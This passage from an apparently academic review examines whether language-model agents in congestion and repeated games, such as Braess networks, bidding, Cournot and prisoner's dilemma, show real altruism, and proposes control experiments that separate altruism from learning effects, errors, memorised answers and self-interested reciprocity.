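The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The rule does not include anyone else's cost. Still, over 100,000 rounds, with 40 runs for each setting, average costs fell below the equilibrium level of 2 and were lowest with learning rates of about 0.6 to 0.8.

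Random exploration directly contributes little to the improvement. If everyone otherwise stayed on the bridge route, it would lower the average travel time only from 2 to about 1.99. The improvement comes from cycles, which Carissimo and colleagues attribute to delay. An agent updates its estimate only for the route it has just taken, so its estimates for the other two go out of date. When the bridge route fills up, an outer route that the agent remembers from a less crowded time can look faster. Many agents switch at about the same time, and the average travel time drops sharply. It then rises slowly towards 2 as agents discover, mostly through their rare random choices, that the bridge route is faster again. Fast learners go through these cycles more often and spend less time near the equilibrium.

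When the simulated agents also learned from the costs of the routes they had not taken, the cycles weakened, and with immediate feedback they could disappear, leaving the group at the selfish equilibrium. Full feedback is therefore a useful way to check whether outdated estimates explain agents' apparent restraint. They are unlikely to explain it in the GPT-4o agents, which came closer to equilibrium when they had less information.

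The low average cost also depends on every agent learning at a similar, fast rate. When the others all use a learning rate of 0.6, a single agent does better by lowering its own to about 0.01, because it averages out the fluctuations the others cause. If designers each selfishly set the rates for their own agents, they would lose most of the benefit.

Other selfish learners settle at the selfish equilibrium. In *D3C* (2020), agents that use gradient descent to lower their own costs in small steps do so in a Braess network, with a total cost 80/65 times the optimum. The signals that learners receive also affect the outcome. In simulations by Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, a recommender steers a group of Q-learners towards the system optimum by choosing which signal each one sees, without changing anyone's costs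 or goals.

#### The Price of Learning

Learners may spend a long time away from equilibrium, so Michailidis and colleagues propose a measure for each round, called the Price of Learning. It is the expected total cost given how the agents choose at time $t$, divided by the cost of the system optimum. It resembles the price of anarchy but uses the agents' actual behaviour instead of the selfish equilibrium.

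In their Braess network with two starting points and 200 agents, the total cost is 400 at the selfish equilibrium and 300 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.33. Q-learners with equal learning rates settled between these two costs, even though their random exploration faded over the 10,000 rounds. Such a group would close 40 per cent of the gap between equilibrium and optimum, with no concern for others, if it settled at a Price of Learning of 1.2.

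When travellers from one starting point learned faster, they gained a lasting advantage over the rest, while the group's total stayed about the same. In a record of route choices and travel times, the slow learners could look like altruists, because they take longer journeys that benefit others.

The measure suggests using the cost of selfish learners after the same number of rounds as a baseline for language models, which is stricter than using the equilibrium cost. A group of agents would need a lower cost than those learners to be credited with altruism. Choosing the learners is difficult because gradient descent and Q-learning give different baselines on the same kind of network.

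### Routes that are almost as quick

Travellers may also ignore small differences in travel time. In an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, every traveller's route takes at most $1+\epsilon$ times as long as the quickest one. On Pigou's two roads, travellers with a tolerance of $\epsilon$ can leave as little as $1/(1+\epsilon)$ of the traffic on the congestible road. An altruism weight of $w$ leaves $1/(1+w)$ there, so a tolerance of 10 per cent can produce the same split of traffic as a weight of 0.1.

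Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, calculate how large the effect can be for very many travellers. In one example, traffic passes through ten copies of Pigou's network in a row, and a different tenth of it takes the fixed road in each copy. Everyone's journey is then only about 1 per cent longer than the quickest available, yet 9 per cent shorter than at the selfish equilibrium. This closes 36 per cent of the gap between the selfish equilibrium and the social optimum, whereas the same 1 per cent tolerance closes at most about 4 per cent on a single copy.

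For linear costs, their exact bound on the ratio of the approximate to the equilibrium cost is

$$1 - \theta + \theta^2, \qquad \theta = \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + 4\epsilon} - \epsilon}{2},$$

for tolerances up to a half. A tolerance of 5 per cent gives $\theta = 0.2$, so it can lower the total by as much as 16 per cent, when even perfect altruism can never save more than 25. For small tolerances the possible saving grows with the square root of $\epsilon$, and this holds even on networks of the Braess family whose routes have at most three links. On series-parallel networks it grows only in proportion to $\epsilon$ times the number of links on the longest route.

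These are limits on how much tolerance could reduce the total, and tolerant travellers may just as well raise it. On general networks, the largest possible increase is also of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

In the 18-player Braess network, the first agent to leave the bridge route pays 390 instead of 360, or 8 per cent more. If agents ignored differences of up to 10 per cent, two could leave by different outer routes, which would close 25 per cent of the gap. With 20 players, the first agent to leave pays only 2.5 per cent more. The students in Hong Kong converged on the bridge route even then, so apparently they did not ignore a difference that small. Whether language models would ignore it is an open question. An agent that rounds its estimates or describes two routes as "about the same" could leave the bridge route without meaning to help anyone.

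### Misread rules and remembered answers

A consistent misreading can imitate altruism better than random mistakes do. Suppose every agent overlooks the congestible link on the outer routes and thinks they cost 210 in total, but correctly sees that the bridge route costs 10 points for every user of each congestible link. Agents then leave the bridge route until the two links have about 21 users between them, which means two or three agents remain on the bridge route. If the others divide evenly between the outer routes, the total cost is 5,360, which is the system optimum.

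A full altruist counts the cost of a congestible link roughly twice, once for itself and once for the delay to others, and compares that with the fixed 210. The confused agent also compares the sum of two congestible costs with 210, though for a different reason. Its choices would therefore respond to the fixed cost much as an altruist's do, but it would ignore bystanders. A simpler way to tell them apart is to ask each agent, before it chooses, what every route would cost under given traffic.

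A language model's choice may also reflect what it has learned about the game. Descriptions of Braess's network, a standard example, usually explain that selfish drivers all take the new link and that they would be better off without it. A model that has learned such descriptions might recall the first point and take the link, or recall the second and avoid it. It would seem selfish in the first case and considerate in the second, but neither choice would show how it weighs costs in an unfamiliar situation. No experiment with language models in routing games appears to have tested directly for this kind of recall. Goodyear and colleagues renamed two junctions, but only to reduce label bias.

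New names or a new story may not be enough, since a model can recognise the structure. A better test would change the numbers so that the standard answer is wrong. If the fixed-cost links cost 105 instead of 210, ten selfish agents will use each congestible link, and only two will take the bridge route. A group that still crowds onto the bridge route is probably repeating a remembered solution, or at least hasn't worked out the costs.

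### Signs that distinguish the explanations

The table shows how agents would respond if leaving the bridge route hurt them more or helped others more, and what their restraint would look like over many rounds.

| Reason for leaving the bridge route | Higher cost to the agent | Greater benefit to others | Over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Fewer leave | More leave | Steady, unless others' selfishness discourages it |
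| Logit errors | Fewer leave | No change | Steady on average, with different agents leaving each time |
| Indifference to small differences | Nobody leaves once the difference exceeds the tolerance | No change | Steady |
| Trial-and-error learning | Fewer leave | No change | Fades or goes in cycles |
| Misread rules | Depends on the mistake | No change | Fades if feedback exposes the mistake |
| A remembered answer | No change | No change | Steady |

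The benefit to others is the most informative of the three, because only altruism predicts a response to it. But a language model may also respond because a prompt that mentions ten bystanders suggests that the experimenter expects it to be considerate. Varying the number of bystanders would help distinguish these causes, since an agent that weighs their costs should react more strongly to 20 than to two, while an agent that reacts only to their being mentioned would not.

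Whether restraint lasts over rounds is weaker evidence. Restraint that fades looks like learning, but Goeree and colleagues note that people in public-goods experiments also become frustrated when others do not contribute, and a considerate agent might give up for the same reason. Lasting restraint may come from indifference, from a misreading that feedback never corrects, or from a fixed rate of random error. Tracking individual agents as well as the total helps, though copies of one model may all have the same error rate and altruism weight.

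Agents' explanations of their choices are more useful for finding mistakes than for establishing motives. An experimenter can check a stated cost against the rules, count how often agents get it wrong, and recalculate the altruism weight using only the choices of agents that got it right. The experimenter can't check a stated wish to help in the same way. An agent whose choice resulted from sampling noise will still give a reason when asked, and that reason may sound as considerate as an altruistic agent's.

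## Cooperation that self-interest can explain

In a game with several rounds, a selfish agent that understands the costs and makes no mistakes may still avoid the bridge route just because it expects the other agents to respond later to what it does now.

### Today's gain against tomorrow's loss

When the 18 agents in the Braess network are split nine and nine over the outer routes, an agent that switches to the bridge route saves 110 in that round. If the other 17 then switch to the bridge route and stay there, everyone pays 360 per round instead of 300, so the first agent loses its gain within two rounds.

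If the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, an agent can expect $\delta/(1-\delta)$ further rounds. Staying off the bridge route is then in its own interest when

$$60\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 110, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \tfrac{11}{17} \approx 0.65.$$

The threat is credible because the bridge route minimizes the cost to each agent that carries it out. In an open-ended game, agents who count only their own costs can therefore avoid the bridge route at a Nash equilibrium. An experimenter who compared their choices with the single-round equilibrium would infer an altruism weight above 1.22.

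This restraint is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but so is taking the bridge route in every round, so theory does not predict restraint. Restraint is also fragile in a group this large. If each agent takes the bridge route by mistake in one round out of 100, at least one agent does so in about one round out of six, and a group that retaliated permanently after any lapse would soon be back at 360 each.

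#### When everyone knows the last round

If everyone knows which round is last, selfish agents take the bridge route in that round because nobody can respond afterwards. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they take the bridge route then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short proof of this argument, called backward induction, for a game in which players can pay to help one another.

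The argument requires a single round to have only one equilibrium, as in the Braess network. The ten-agent El Farol game has many equilibria, because any six agents can take the places at the bar. The group could reserve the final round's places for agents that had held back earlier, which would give selfish agents a reason to hold back even though they know when the game ends.

Backward induction also assumes that every player is sure the others reason the same way. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt about this is enough to change the result. If the other player might be someone who repays cooperation, a selfish player is better off cooperating until shortly before the end. The prediction that selfish players won't cooperate is therefore much more reliable for the last round than for earlier ones.

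### Bidding for a shared resource

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found cooperation among language-model agents in two repeated games. In the first, agents bid for shares of a fixed network capacity $C$. Each agent pays its bid $x_i$ and receives capacity in proportion to it, so its payoff is

$$\pi_i = U_i\!\left(\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\,C\right) - x_i,$$

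where $U_i$ is the value of the capacity to that agent. In the main example, two agents share one unit of capacity, which is worth 2 to either of them.

The second is a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses a quantity $x_i$ and earns $b\,x_i - x_i\sum_j x_j$. Each unit costs an amount equal to the total quantity all the agents choose, much as the travel time on Pigou's congestible road equals the number of people on it. The example has two agents and $b = 15$.

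The table gives benchmarks calculated from these formulas. Price-taking agents ignore their own effect on the price.

| Benchmark | Bid | Payoff to each bidder | Cournot quantity | Payoff to each Cournot agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Cooperative | close to 0 | close to 1 | 3.75 | 28.1 |

In the bidding game, agents who cooperate gain at the network manager's expense. The agents use all the capacity, worth 2 in total, whatever they bid. If both lower their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, the manager's income falls from 1 to 0.2 and the agents keep the difference. Their cooperation is therefore more like a cartel than like drivers making room for one another. Yao and colleagues mention a theoretical result that selfish bidding can waste up to a quarter of the possible value, but that waste arises when capacity goes to agents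 who value it less, which cannot happen here.

#### Three kinds of prompt

The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro, each in a separate session. Yao and colleagues say that other models gave similar results but report no figures for them. When prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents converged on the Nash equilibrium. When prompted to maximise their total over a stated number of rounds, they recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions very slowly. If the prompt left out the number of rounds, play became unstable.

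The agents cooperated most clearly after a third prompt, written for a ten-round bidding game. It explained that both agents would gain by lowering their bids together, and advised each to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a low bid from the other, and punish exploitation by bidding high. In three successive runs, the agents approached the best joint payoff. The summary that agents "tend to cooperate" under multi-round prompts leaves out how much of the strategy this prompt supplied.

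In one run, an agent bid 0.1 against the other's 0.2 and earned 0.57. It could have earned about 0.94 by bidding 0.43. In its reasoning, it decided to keep its bid low because the other agent would probably match it, which would give each of them 0.90. The low bid sacrificed payoff in that round, but the agent described it as an investment. Once both bid 0.1, an agent that cheated would gain 0.31 once, and a return to the Nash equilibrium would lower its payoff by 0.40 in every later round.

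#### An altruism weight that disappears

To describe such reasoning, Yao and colleagues suppose that an agent maximises

$$V_i = \pi_i + \theta_i\sum_{j\ne i}\hat\pi_{i,j} - \frac{\gamma_i}{2}\sum_{j\ne i}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

Here $\hat\pi_{i,j}$ is agent $i$'s estimate of agent $j$'s payoff, and $\gamma_i$ measures agent $i$'s dislike of unequal actions. The weight $\theta_i$ has the same role as the altruism weight $w$. When $\gamma_i = 0$, the first agent's weight in the Cournot example is $(15 - 2x_1 - x_2)/x_2$.

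Both agents began at the Nash quantity of 5, which implies a weight of 0. The first then cut its quantity to 4, which implies a weight of 0.4. The second followed, and by round 5 both had reached a quantity of 3.75 and a weight of 1, which would normally mean full altruism. In round 9, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 while the other's was 3.75, and the first agent's weight fell to 0.6. In the final round, an agent chose 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5, which implies a weight of 0.

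Each unit an agent gave up near the end still helped the other agent as it had in round 5, and the only change was that the other could no longer respond in a later round. That change would end cooperation for the sake of later rounds, but not a stable concern for the other agent. Yao and colleagues call this pattern altruism that decays with the remaining horizon, but self-interest alone explains it.

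A test of retaliation supports the same reading. When the researchers made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other went back to 5. After the first agent dropped to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues read this as a weight of 1 with $\gamma = 0$, but their formula gives 2 for these quantities. A weight of 2 would mean that the agent cared twice as much about its recent exploiter as about itself. A simpler explanation is that it accepted an offer to resume cooperation.

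They also propose a rule for how the weight $\theta$ changes. It multiplies the share of rounds remaining by one factor for how well agents can see each other's actions and another for the other agent's last deviation. In a ten-round game, the rule allows $\theta$ to be at most 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but the values they calculated from the agents' choices were 1 and 0.6, so the rule describes the direction of change better than its size.

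Fairness is harder to dismiss as an explanation, since Yao and colleagues found it throughout the agents' reasoning. In games with more than two agents, cooperation failed when the agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, although the total determines the price. The researchers conclude that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness. But agents that match or punish others also need to see what each one did, so the failure is also consistent with self-interested reciprocity.

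When the two agents valued the good very differently, they switched abruptly to selfish play. To maximize their total payoff, the agent with the lower value would have had to buy nothing. A full altruist who knew both values would have done that, but these agents did not know each other's values and tended to assume they were equal.

### People who learn to take turns

Given enough time, people can reach the system optimum on two roads without caring about each other. In *How individuals learn to take turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005), 24 pairs of people chose between a freeway and a side road for 300 rounds. If both players took the freeway, each earned 0 points. If one took the side road, that player lost 100 points and the other gained 300. If both took the side road, each lost 200. The freeway is always the better choice in a single round, but players who take turns average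 100 points a round.

In the first 50 rounds, average payoffs clustered near 0. By the last 50, many players were earning 100, and 17 of the 24 pairs had settled into lasting turn-taking. The instructions had helped with a hint that everyone could average 100 points through "variable, situation-dependent decisions". People changed roads less often in control experiments without this hint.

A player who takes the side road gives up 100 points, and the other player gains 300. In a single round, a player would do this only with an altruism weight of at least one third. In a repeated game where the players take turns on the side road, a selfish player will also do it if the game continues with a probability of at least one third and skipping a turn would end the alternation for good, because taking the side road now secures the next turn on the freeway.

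Helbing and colleagues reproduced the change to cooperation with simulated players who needed neither altruism nor foresight. Each player tended to drop a response that had recently earned less than its average, and sometimes tried another at random. Without the random changes, cooperation never emerged. In the experiment, pairs also failed to cooperate when one player changed roads too rarely for the two to discover the pattern.

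Chance discovery becomes much harder in larger groups. If $N$ players change roads independently with frequencies $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the expected wait until exactly half of them swap places with the other half is

$$T = 2^N\,\frac{\bigl((N/2)!\bigr)^2}{N!}\,\prod_{l=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_l}.$$

If each player switches routes in one round out of five, turn-taking would take on average 50 rounds to start by chance with two players, about 1,700 with four, and about 20 trillion with 18. Punishment is also less useful in a group, because a player who crowds the freeway in retaliation hurts everyone on it. Groups of four new players rarely learned to take turns within 300 rounds, though four players who had already learned to do so in pairs managed it quickly. Helbing and colleagues consider such spontaneous cooperation unlikely in real traffic.

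Language models have been worse at taking turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. People typically alternate, but GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round. A prompting method called SCoT significantly improved its coordination. The agents that Ezaki and colleagues tested also did not take turns when they had no traffic broadcast, because nearly all of them changed roads together.

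### What happens when the horizon changes

If agents cooperate because they expect to benefit in later rounds, they should cooperate less when they expect fewer rounds to come. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested this with six models in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some prompts stated the number of rounds, while others gave the probability of another round. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

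| What players knew | People who cooperated | Language models that cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10% | 16% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21% | 24% |
| Continues with probability 0 | 9% | 33% |
| Continues with probability 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| Continues with probability 0.75 | 38% | 38% |

A game that continues with probability 0 has exactly one round, and people treated the two descriptions alike. The models, however, cooperated twice as often when the prompt gave a continuation probability of 0 as when it described a single round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 to 100 per cent. An experimenter who compared a single round with an open-ended game could therefore mistake a reaction to the wording for a reaction to the prospect of future rounds.

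The models also hardly responded to the continuation probability itself. With these payoffs, steady mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if that probability is at least 0.54. People cooperated more when it rose from 0.5 to 0.75, but the models did not. *CoopEval* (2026) likewise found that cooperation in repeated games barely changed between continuation probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), however, responses differed between models. A Gemini model began defecting unconditionally when the chance of the game ending after each round reached 75 per cent, while an OpenAI model became more forgiving as that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent.

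#### Cooperation in the last round

Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, using prompts that stated the number of rounds. In ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 per cent through round 9, then never in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also fell to zero. This pattern resembles behaviour in the final round of the Cournot game and fits the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described.

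Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for this model, which would make it the better candidate for altruism. However, its cooperation depended heavily on what the other player had just done. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. If those rates also held in round 10, about 59 per cent of its opponents would have cooperated in round 9. The opponents were fixed programs, and each model played each game only once against each program, so the figures for individual models are imprecise.

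Cooperation in the last round also does not prove concern for others, because the model may not have considered that the round was the last. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a larger model reacted to the stated length of the game but did not change its play as the end approached, and smaller models ignored the length. Affonso raises the same caveat about the Claude models.

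An experimenter also has to tell the agents when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent through the last of 15 rounds. The prompts gave the round number but not the length of the game, so the agents could not tell that round 15 was the last. The paper therefore does not count this cooperation as a departure from selfish equilibrium.

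### A test for routing games

In the Braess network, an experimenter can remove the prospect of retaliation without changing any cost. The predictions below are for agents who understand the rules.

| Version of the game | Can others respond? | A selfish agent | An agent with a high enough altruism weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | No | Takes the bridge route | Leaves it |
| Known length | Not after the last round | Takes it in the last round, and under strict backward induction in every round | Leaves it, including in the last round |
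| Open end, results shown each round | Yes | May leave it | Leaves it |
| Open end, results hidden until the game is over | No | Takes it | Leaves it |

In the last version, agents can retaliate even if the experimenter hides who chose which route. If one agent moves from the outer route through L to the bridge route, the cost to each of the nine agents on the route through R rises from 300 to 310, so they can tell that someone moved. The experimenter therefore has to withhold the agents' own costs as well as the traffic counts, and tell the agents in advance that nobody will see either.

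The prompts should otherwise be identical, because merely mentioning continuation strongly affected some models. Every prompt could include the same sentence about continuation, with only the probability changing from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9. In the example with nine agents on each outer route, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep selfish agents off the bridge route at 0.9 but not at 0.5. Agents should also say before each choice whether anyone can react to it, so that the experimenter can distinguish agents that disregard later rounds from those that have not understood that there are none.

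No published routing experiment with language models appears to have compared all these versions. If agents kept leaving the bridge route when nobody could respond, repeated-game self-interest could not explain it. If they stopped, they might still have some concern for others. An agent that is generous only to generous agents cannot tell whether the others are giving way if the results are hidden.

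## Control runs with known motives and fixed traffic

A test of altruism should give a score near zero to agents that count only their own cost, and a high score to agents that count everyone's cost equally. An experimenter can check this by telling agents which cost to minimise. In the 18-player Braess network, agents that minimise their own cost should all take the bridge route and close none of the gap between the selfish equilibrium and the system optimum. Agents that minimise the total cost should close up to 93 per cent of the gap, the most they can expect on average without agreeing on roles. If both groups score about the same, the game is measuring how well agents calculate and coordinate, and the score of a third group with no stated goal would be weak evidence about its altruism.

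### Telling agents what to want

Goodyear and colleagues in effect ran the selfish half of this check, because their prompt told every agent to maximise its own payoff. All eight groups should therefore have scored close to zero, but after the correction for swings between rounds, five closed at least 18 per cent of the gap. This means the selfish end of the scale is in the wrong place for the records of past play those five groups were given.

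The other half is missing. No published routing experiment appears to have told language models to minimise the total cost.

When a prompt names a goal, the agents' choices show how well they pursue it, not what the model would have done without it. To find that out, an experimenter has to remove the sentence about the goal and any words that hint at one, such as "payoff" and "endowment". Ezaki and colleagues' prompt is a borderline case because it names no goal but asks each agent to think about the travel time it expects on each route.

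Even with neutral wording, points and minutes matter to a language model only as much as the prompt or its training makes them matter. An agent without a stated goal has to guess one, and its guess may change with the wording. This guessed goal is the agent's "unprompted motive", and it is best reported next to the results for the two stated goals.

#### How far instructions move the score in other games

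Researchers have given language models known motives in simpler games. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, assigned models different characters in dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. The models' choices were consistent with their characters. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish roles, along with a control, in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma.

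Later results show that a model assigned a role may not act it out fully. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a single word in the dictator game's prompt to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a generous or a selfish player. It gave away 49.1 per cent of the money in the generous role and 22.1 per cent in the selfish one, although a purely selfish player would give nothing. Without a role it gave 46.4 per cent, nearly as much as in the generous role.

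Keeping all the money takes no skill, so the 22.1 per cent is unlikely to be a miscalculation. The word "selfish" describes a character, and a selfish character might still hand over a little. An instruction to keep as much money as possible would be a cleaner control.

In trust games, one player sends money, which is multiplied before it reaches a second player, who decides how much to return. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4 in a selfish role still sent 23 per cent in a single round and 35 per cent in a repeated game. Google's Bard sent about half in both, much as people did, and Claude was inconsistent. These figures are harder to interpret because a selfish sender may send money hoping to get more back.

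Zhang and colleagues also changed the motive without changing the prompt. They computed the difference between the model's internal activity in the generous and selfish roles, then pushed the activity along that direction while the model answered a prompt with no role. In a trust game, the average share sent rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent when they pushed towards generosity and fell to 2.8 per cent when they pushed the other way. The same push hardly changed the answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it did not raise or lower every number the model produced.

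The method requires access to a model's internals, but it would suit the Braess network. A push towards generosity should move agents off the bridge route without changing their answers to questions about route costs. If those answers also changed, the push would have altered more than the motive.

### A social weight applied from outside

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, gave language-model agents an exact concern for others by taking the final choice out of the model's hands. In their game, $n$ agents each demand an amount $x_i$ of a resource with capacity $C$. If the total demand $X$ exceeds the capacity, every agent pays an equal share of a penalty:

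$$R_i = x_i - \frac{\beta}{n}\max(0,\,X - C).$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the group's total penalty for each unit of demand above capacity. It is greater than 1, so each excess unit lowers the group's total payoff. If $\beta$ is less than $n$, the agent that demands the unit still gains, because the others bear most of the penalty.

Each agent maximises $(1-\lambda)R_i + \lambda W/n$, where $W$ is the sum of everyone's payoffs and $\lambda$ is a social weight from 0 to 1. Above capacity, one more unit raises the agent's own payoff by $1 - \beta/n$ and lowers the group's average by $(\beta - 1)/n$. The agent has no reason to demand more when

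$$(1-\lambda)\Bigl(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\Bigr) \le \lambda\,\frac{\beta-1}{n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda \ge \frac{n-\beta}{n-1}.$$

With five agents and $\beta = 1.6$, the threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.85. Because $\lambda$ is a weight on the group average, as in Chen and Kempe's model, this converts to an altruism weight $w$ of only 0.53, which is much less altruism than 0.85 suggests. The same value follows directly from the payoffs, since an extra unit raises the agent's payoff by 0.68 and lowers the other four agents' combined payoff by 1.28, and $0.68/1.28 = 0.53$.

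#### What the runs showed

Mumcu and Yilmaz ran the game for 20 steps with five agents and a capacity of 20. They tried 11 values of $\lambda$ with each of five small models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With $\beta = 1.6$, overload was frequent at low values of $\lambda$ and fell most sharply near 0.85, though more gradually for some models than for others. With $\beta = 3$, the threshold is $\lambda = 0.5$, or $w = 0.17$. In runs with Phi-3.5-mini, the resource was persistently overloaded below that threshold and consistently safe at or above it.

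Each model proposed a few demands. A formula then scored them and picked the best, using a moving average of past demand to forecast the other agents' demand. The models therefore never decided how much the other agents mattered. A random number generator that proposed a similar range of demands would probably have produced much the same transition.

The agreement with theory is also less exact than it looks, because the scores in the program differ from the payoffs in the proof. The private score is the demand divided by the largest demand allowed, $x_{\max}$, and the group score is the forecast group payoff divided by a reference value, for which the paper suggests $C$. With these scores, an agent stops adding to an overload when

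$$\lambda \ge \frac{C}{C + (\beta-1)\,x_{\max}}.$$

If $x_{\max}$ were 10, one threshold would be 0.77 instead of 0.85, and the other would still be 0.5. No single value of $x_{\max}$ gives both published thresholds. With $\lambda$ tested in steps of 0.1, only the runs at 0.8 could have distinguished 0.77 from 0.85.

The method can be used to check an altruism score. In a Braess network, a language model could forecast the traffic while a formula with a known altruism weight chose the route. An experimenter who then calculated the weight from the routes should recover the known value. If agents with a weight of 0.5 scored 0.9, the error would lie in the forecasts, in joint swings between routes or in the calculation, since the motive was fixed.

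### One agent in scripted traffic

In a group, agents have to guess what the others will do, and copies of one model often make the same guess and choose the same route. Both problems disappear if only one driver is a language model and the other 17 follow a script that the prompt reveals. Suppose all 17 take the bridge route. The agent loses 360 points if it joins them and 390 if it takes the outer route through L, but taking the outer route saves each of the others 10 points. The agent doesn't have to predict the traffic, and if it also knows that the script will not react, it has no reason to expect anything in return.

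A selfish agent has an easy task when traffic is fixed. In *Collaboration Between the City and Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (2025), a single self-driving car learned to choose between two routes by trial and error among simulated human drivers who had settled into their routes. Every learning algorithm tested found the best route. A language model that has the cost formulas and the traffic should find it without practice. If it does not, we cannot infer its motives from its choices in a group.

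Scripted traffic also allows a control used in research on people. In some public-goods experiments, participants play with computerised groupmates, which gain nothing from a contribution. A participant who still contributes must have misunderstood the game or have some reason other than helping. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants in this situation were confused about the payoffs. It concludes that apparent altruism in public-goods games comes mostly from confused people trying to earn more for themselves.

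Researchers disagree about how many participants misunderstand public goods games. One team required participants to pass a quiz before playing and found that only 2.5 to 4 per cent misunderstood the game. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in one of that team's two studies, 74 per cent of participants got another comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. One correct answer about route costs is therefore not enough to show that a language model has understood the network.

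In the Braess network, an empty vehicle serves the same purpose as a computerised groupmate. The prompt can state that the 17 other vehicles are driverless and specify how many carry a passenger. Changing that number leaves the traffic and the agent's own costs the same, but a delay to an empty vehicle hurts nobody. If an agent leaves the bridge route just as often when all 17 vehicles are empty as when each carries a passenger, concern for the passengers does not explain its choice.

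(The passengers are fictional too, and a model may treat them accordingly. To give the choice real consequences, an experimenter could let each passenger stand for a person whose bonus depends on the delay.)

### Varying the cost to the agent and the benefit to others

In scripted traffic, passengers can replace the bystanders suggested earlier for whole groups. The fixed cost of the link from L to D determines how much the agent loses by leaving the bridge route. Every prompt gives the number of passengers, even when it is zero, so merely mentioning passengers cannot explain a difference between prompts. The table gives the altruism weight above which an agent should leave the bridge route.

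| Fixed cost of the link | Cost to the agent of leaving | No passengers | 5 passengers | 10 passengers | 17 passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | Never | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 210 | 30 | Never | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 240 | 60 | Never | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 280 | 100 | Never | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The share of choices in which the agent leaves can be plotted against the benefit to the passengers, with one line for each amount the agent loses by leaving. Only an altruist's lines rise, and they start to rise at a larger benefit when the agent loses more by leaving.

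The altruism weight is the effect on an agent's choices of one extra point for the passengers, divided by the effect of a one-point reduction in the agent's own cost. This holds even if the agent makes logit errors or has a fixed preference for one route. If 100 extra points for the passengers change the agent's choices as much as saving 20 points for itself, the weight is 0.2.

A flat response to the benefit is evidence against a fixed altruism weight, but it doesn't rule out every kind of concern for others. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that people did not contribute significantly more when contributions were worth more to the group, which differs from what Goeree and colleagues found. It argues that confusion does not explain the result, partly because only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, although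 the quiz dispute shows that such figures can be weak evidence. A person or language model following a rule such as "do your share" might well ignore the size of the benefit.

The closest test with language models uses the dictator game. In some versions, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the amount given by 0.25 or 4, which changes how much the recipient gets but not how much the giver gives up. Their internal push raised or lowered giving in these versions as expected.

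### New names, stories and order

An altruism weight should stay the same when a change affects nobody's payoffs. Ezaki and colleagues swapped the two road labels between runs, so that a preference for "Route A" would not always favour the same physical road. Their main result also held with invented road names. However, the wording of the warning that others might follow the tip mattered a lot. With the first of two paraphrases, agents still crowded onto one road and stayed there. With the second, the average travel time was 83 minutes instead of 95, and about 25 per cent of agents changed roads each day instead of 7 per cent.

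An experimenter who tried only one version would have missed this. Asking a model the same question 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that wording only, so the number of wordings matters at least as much as the number of repetitions.

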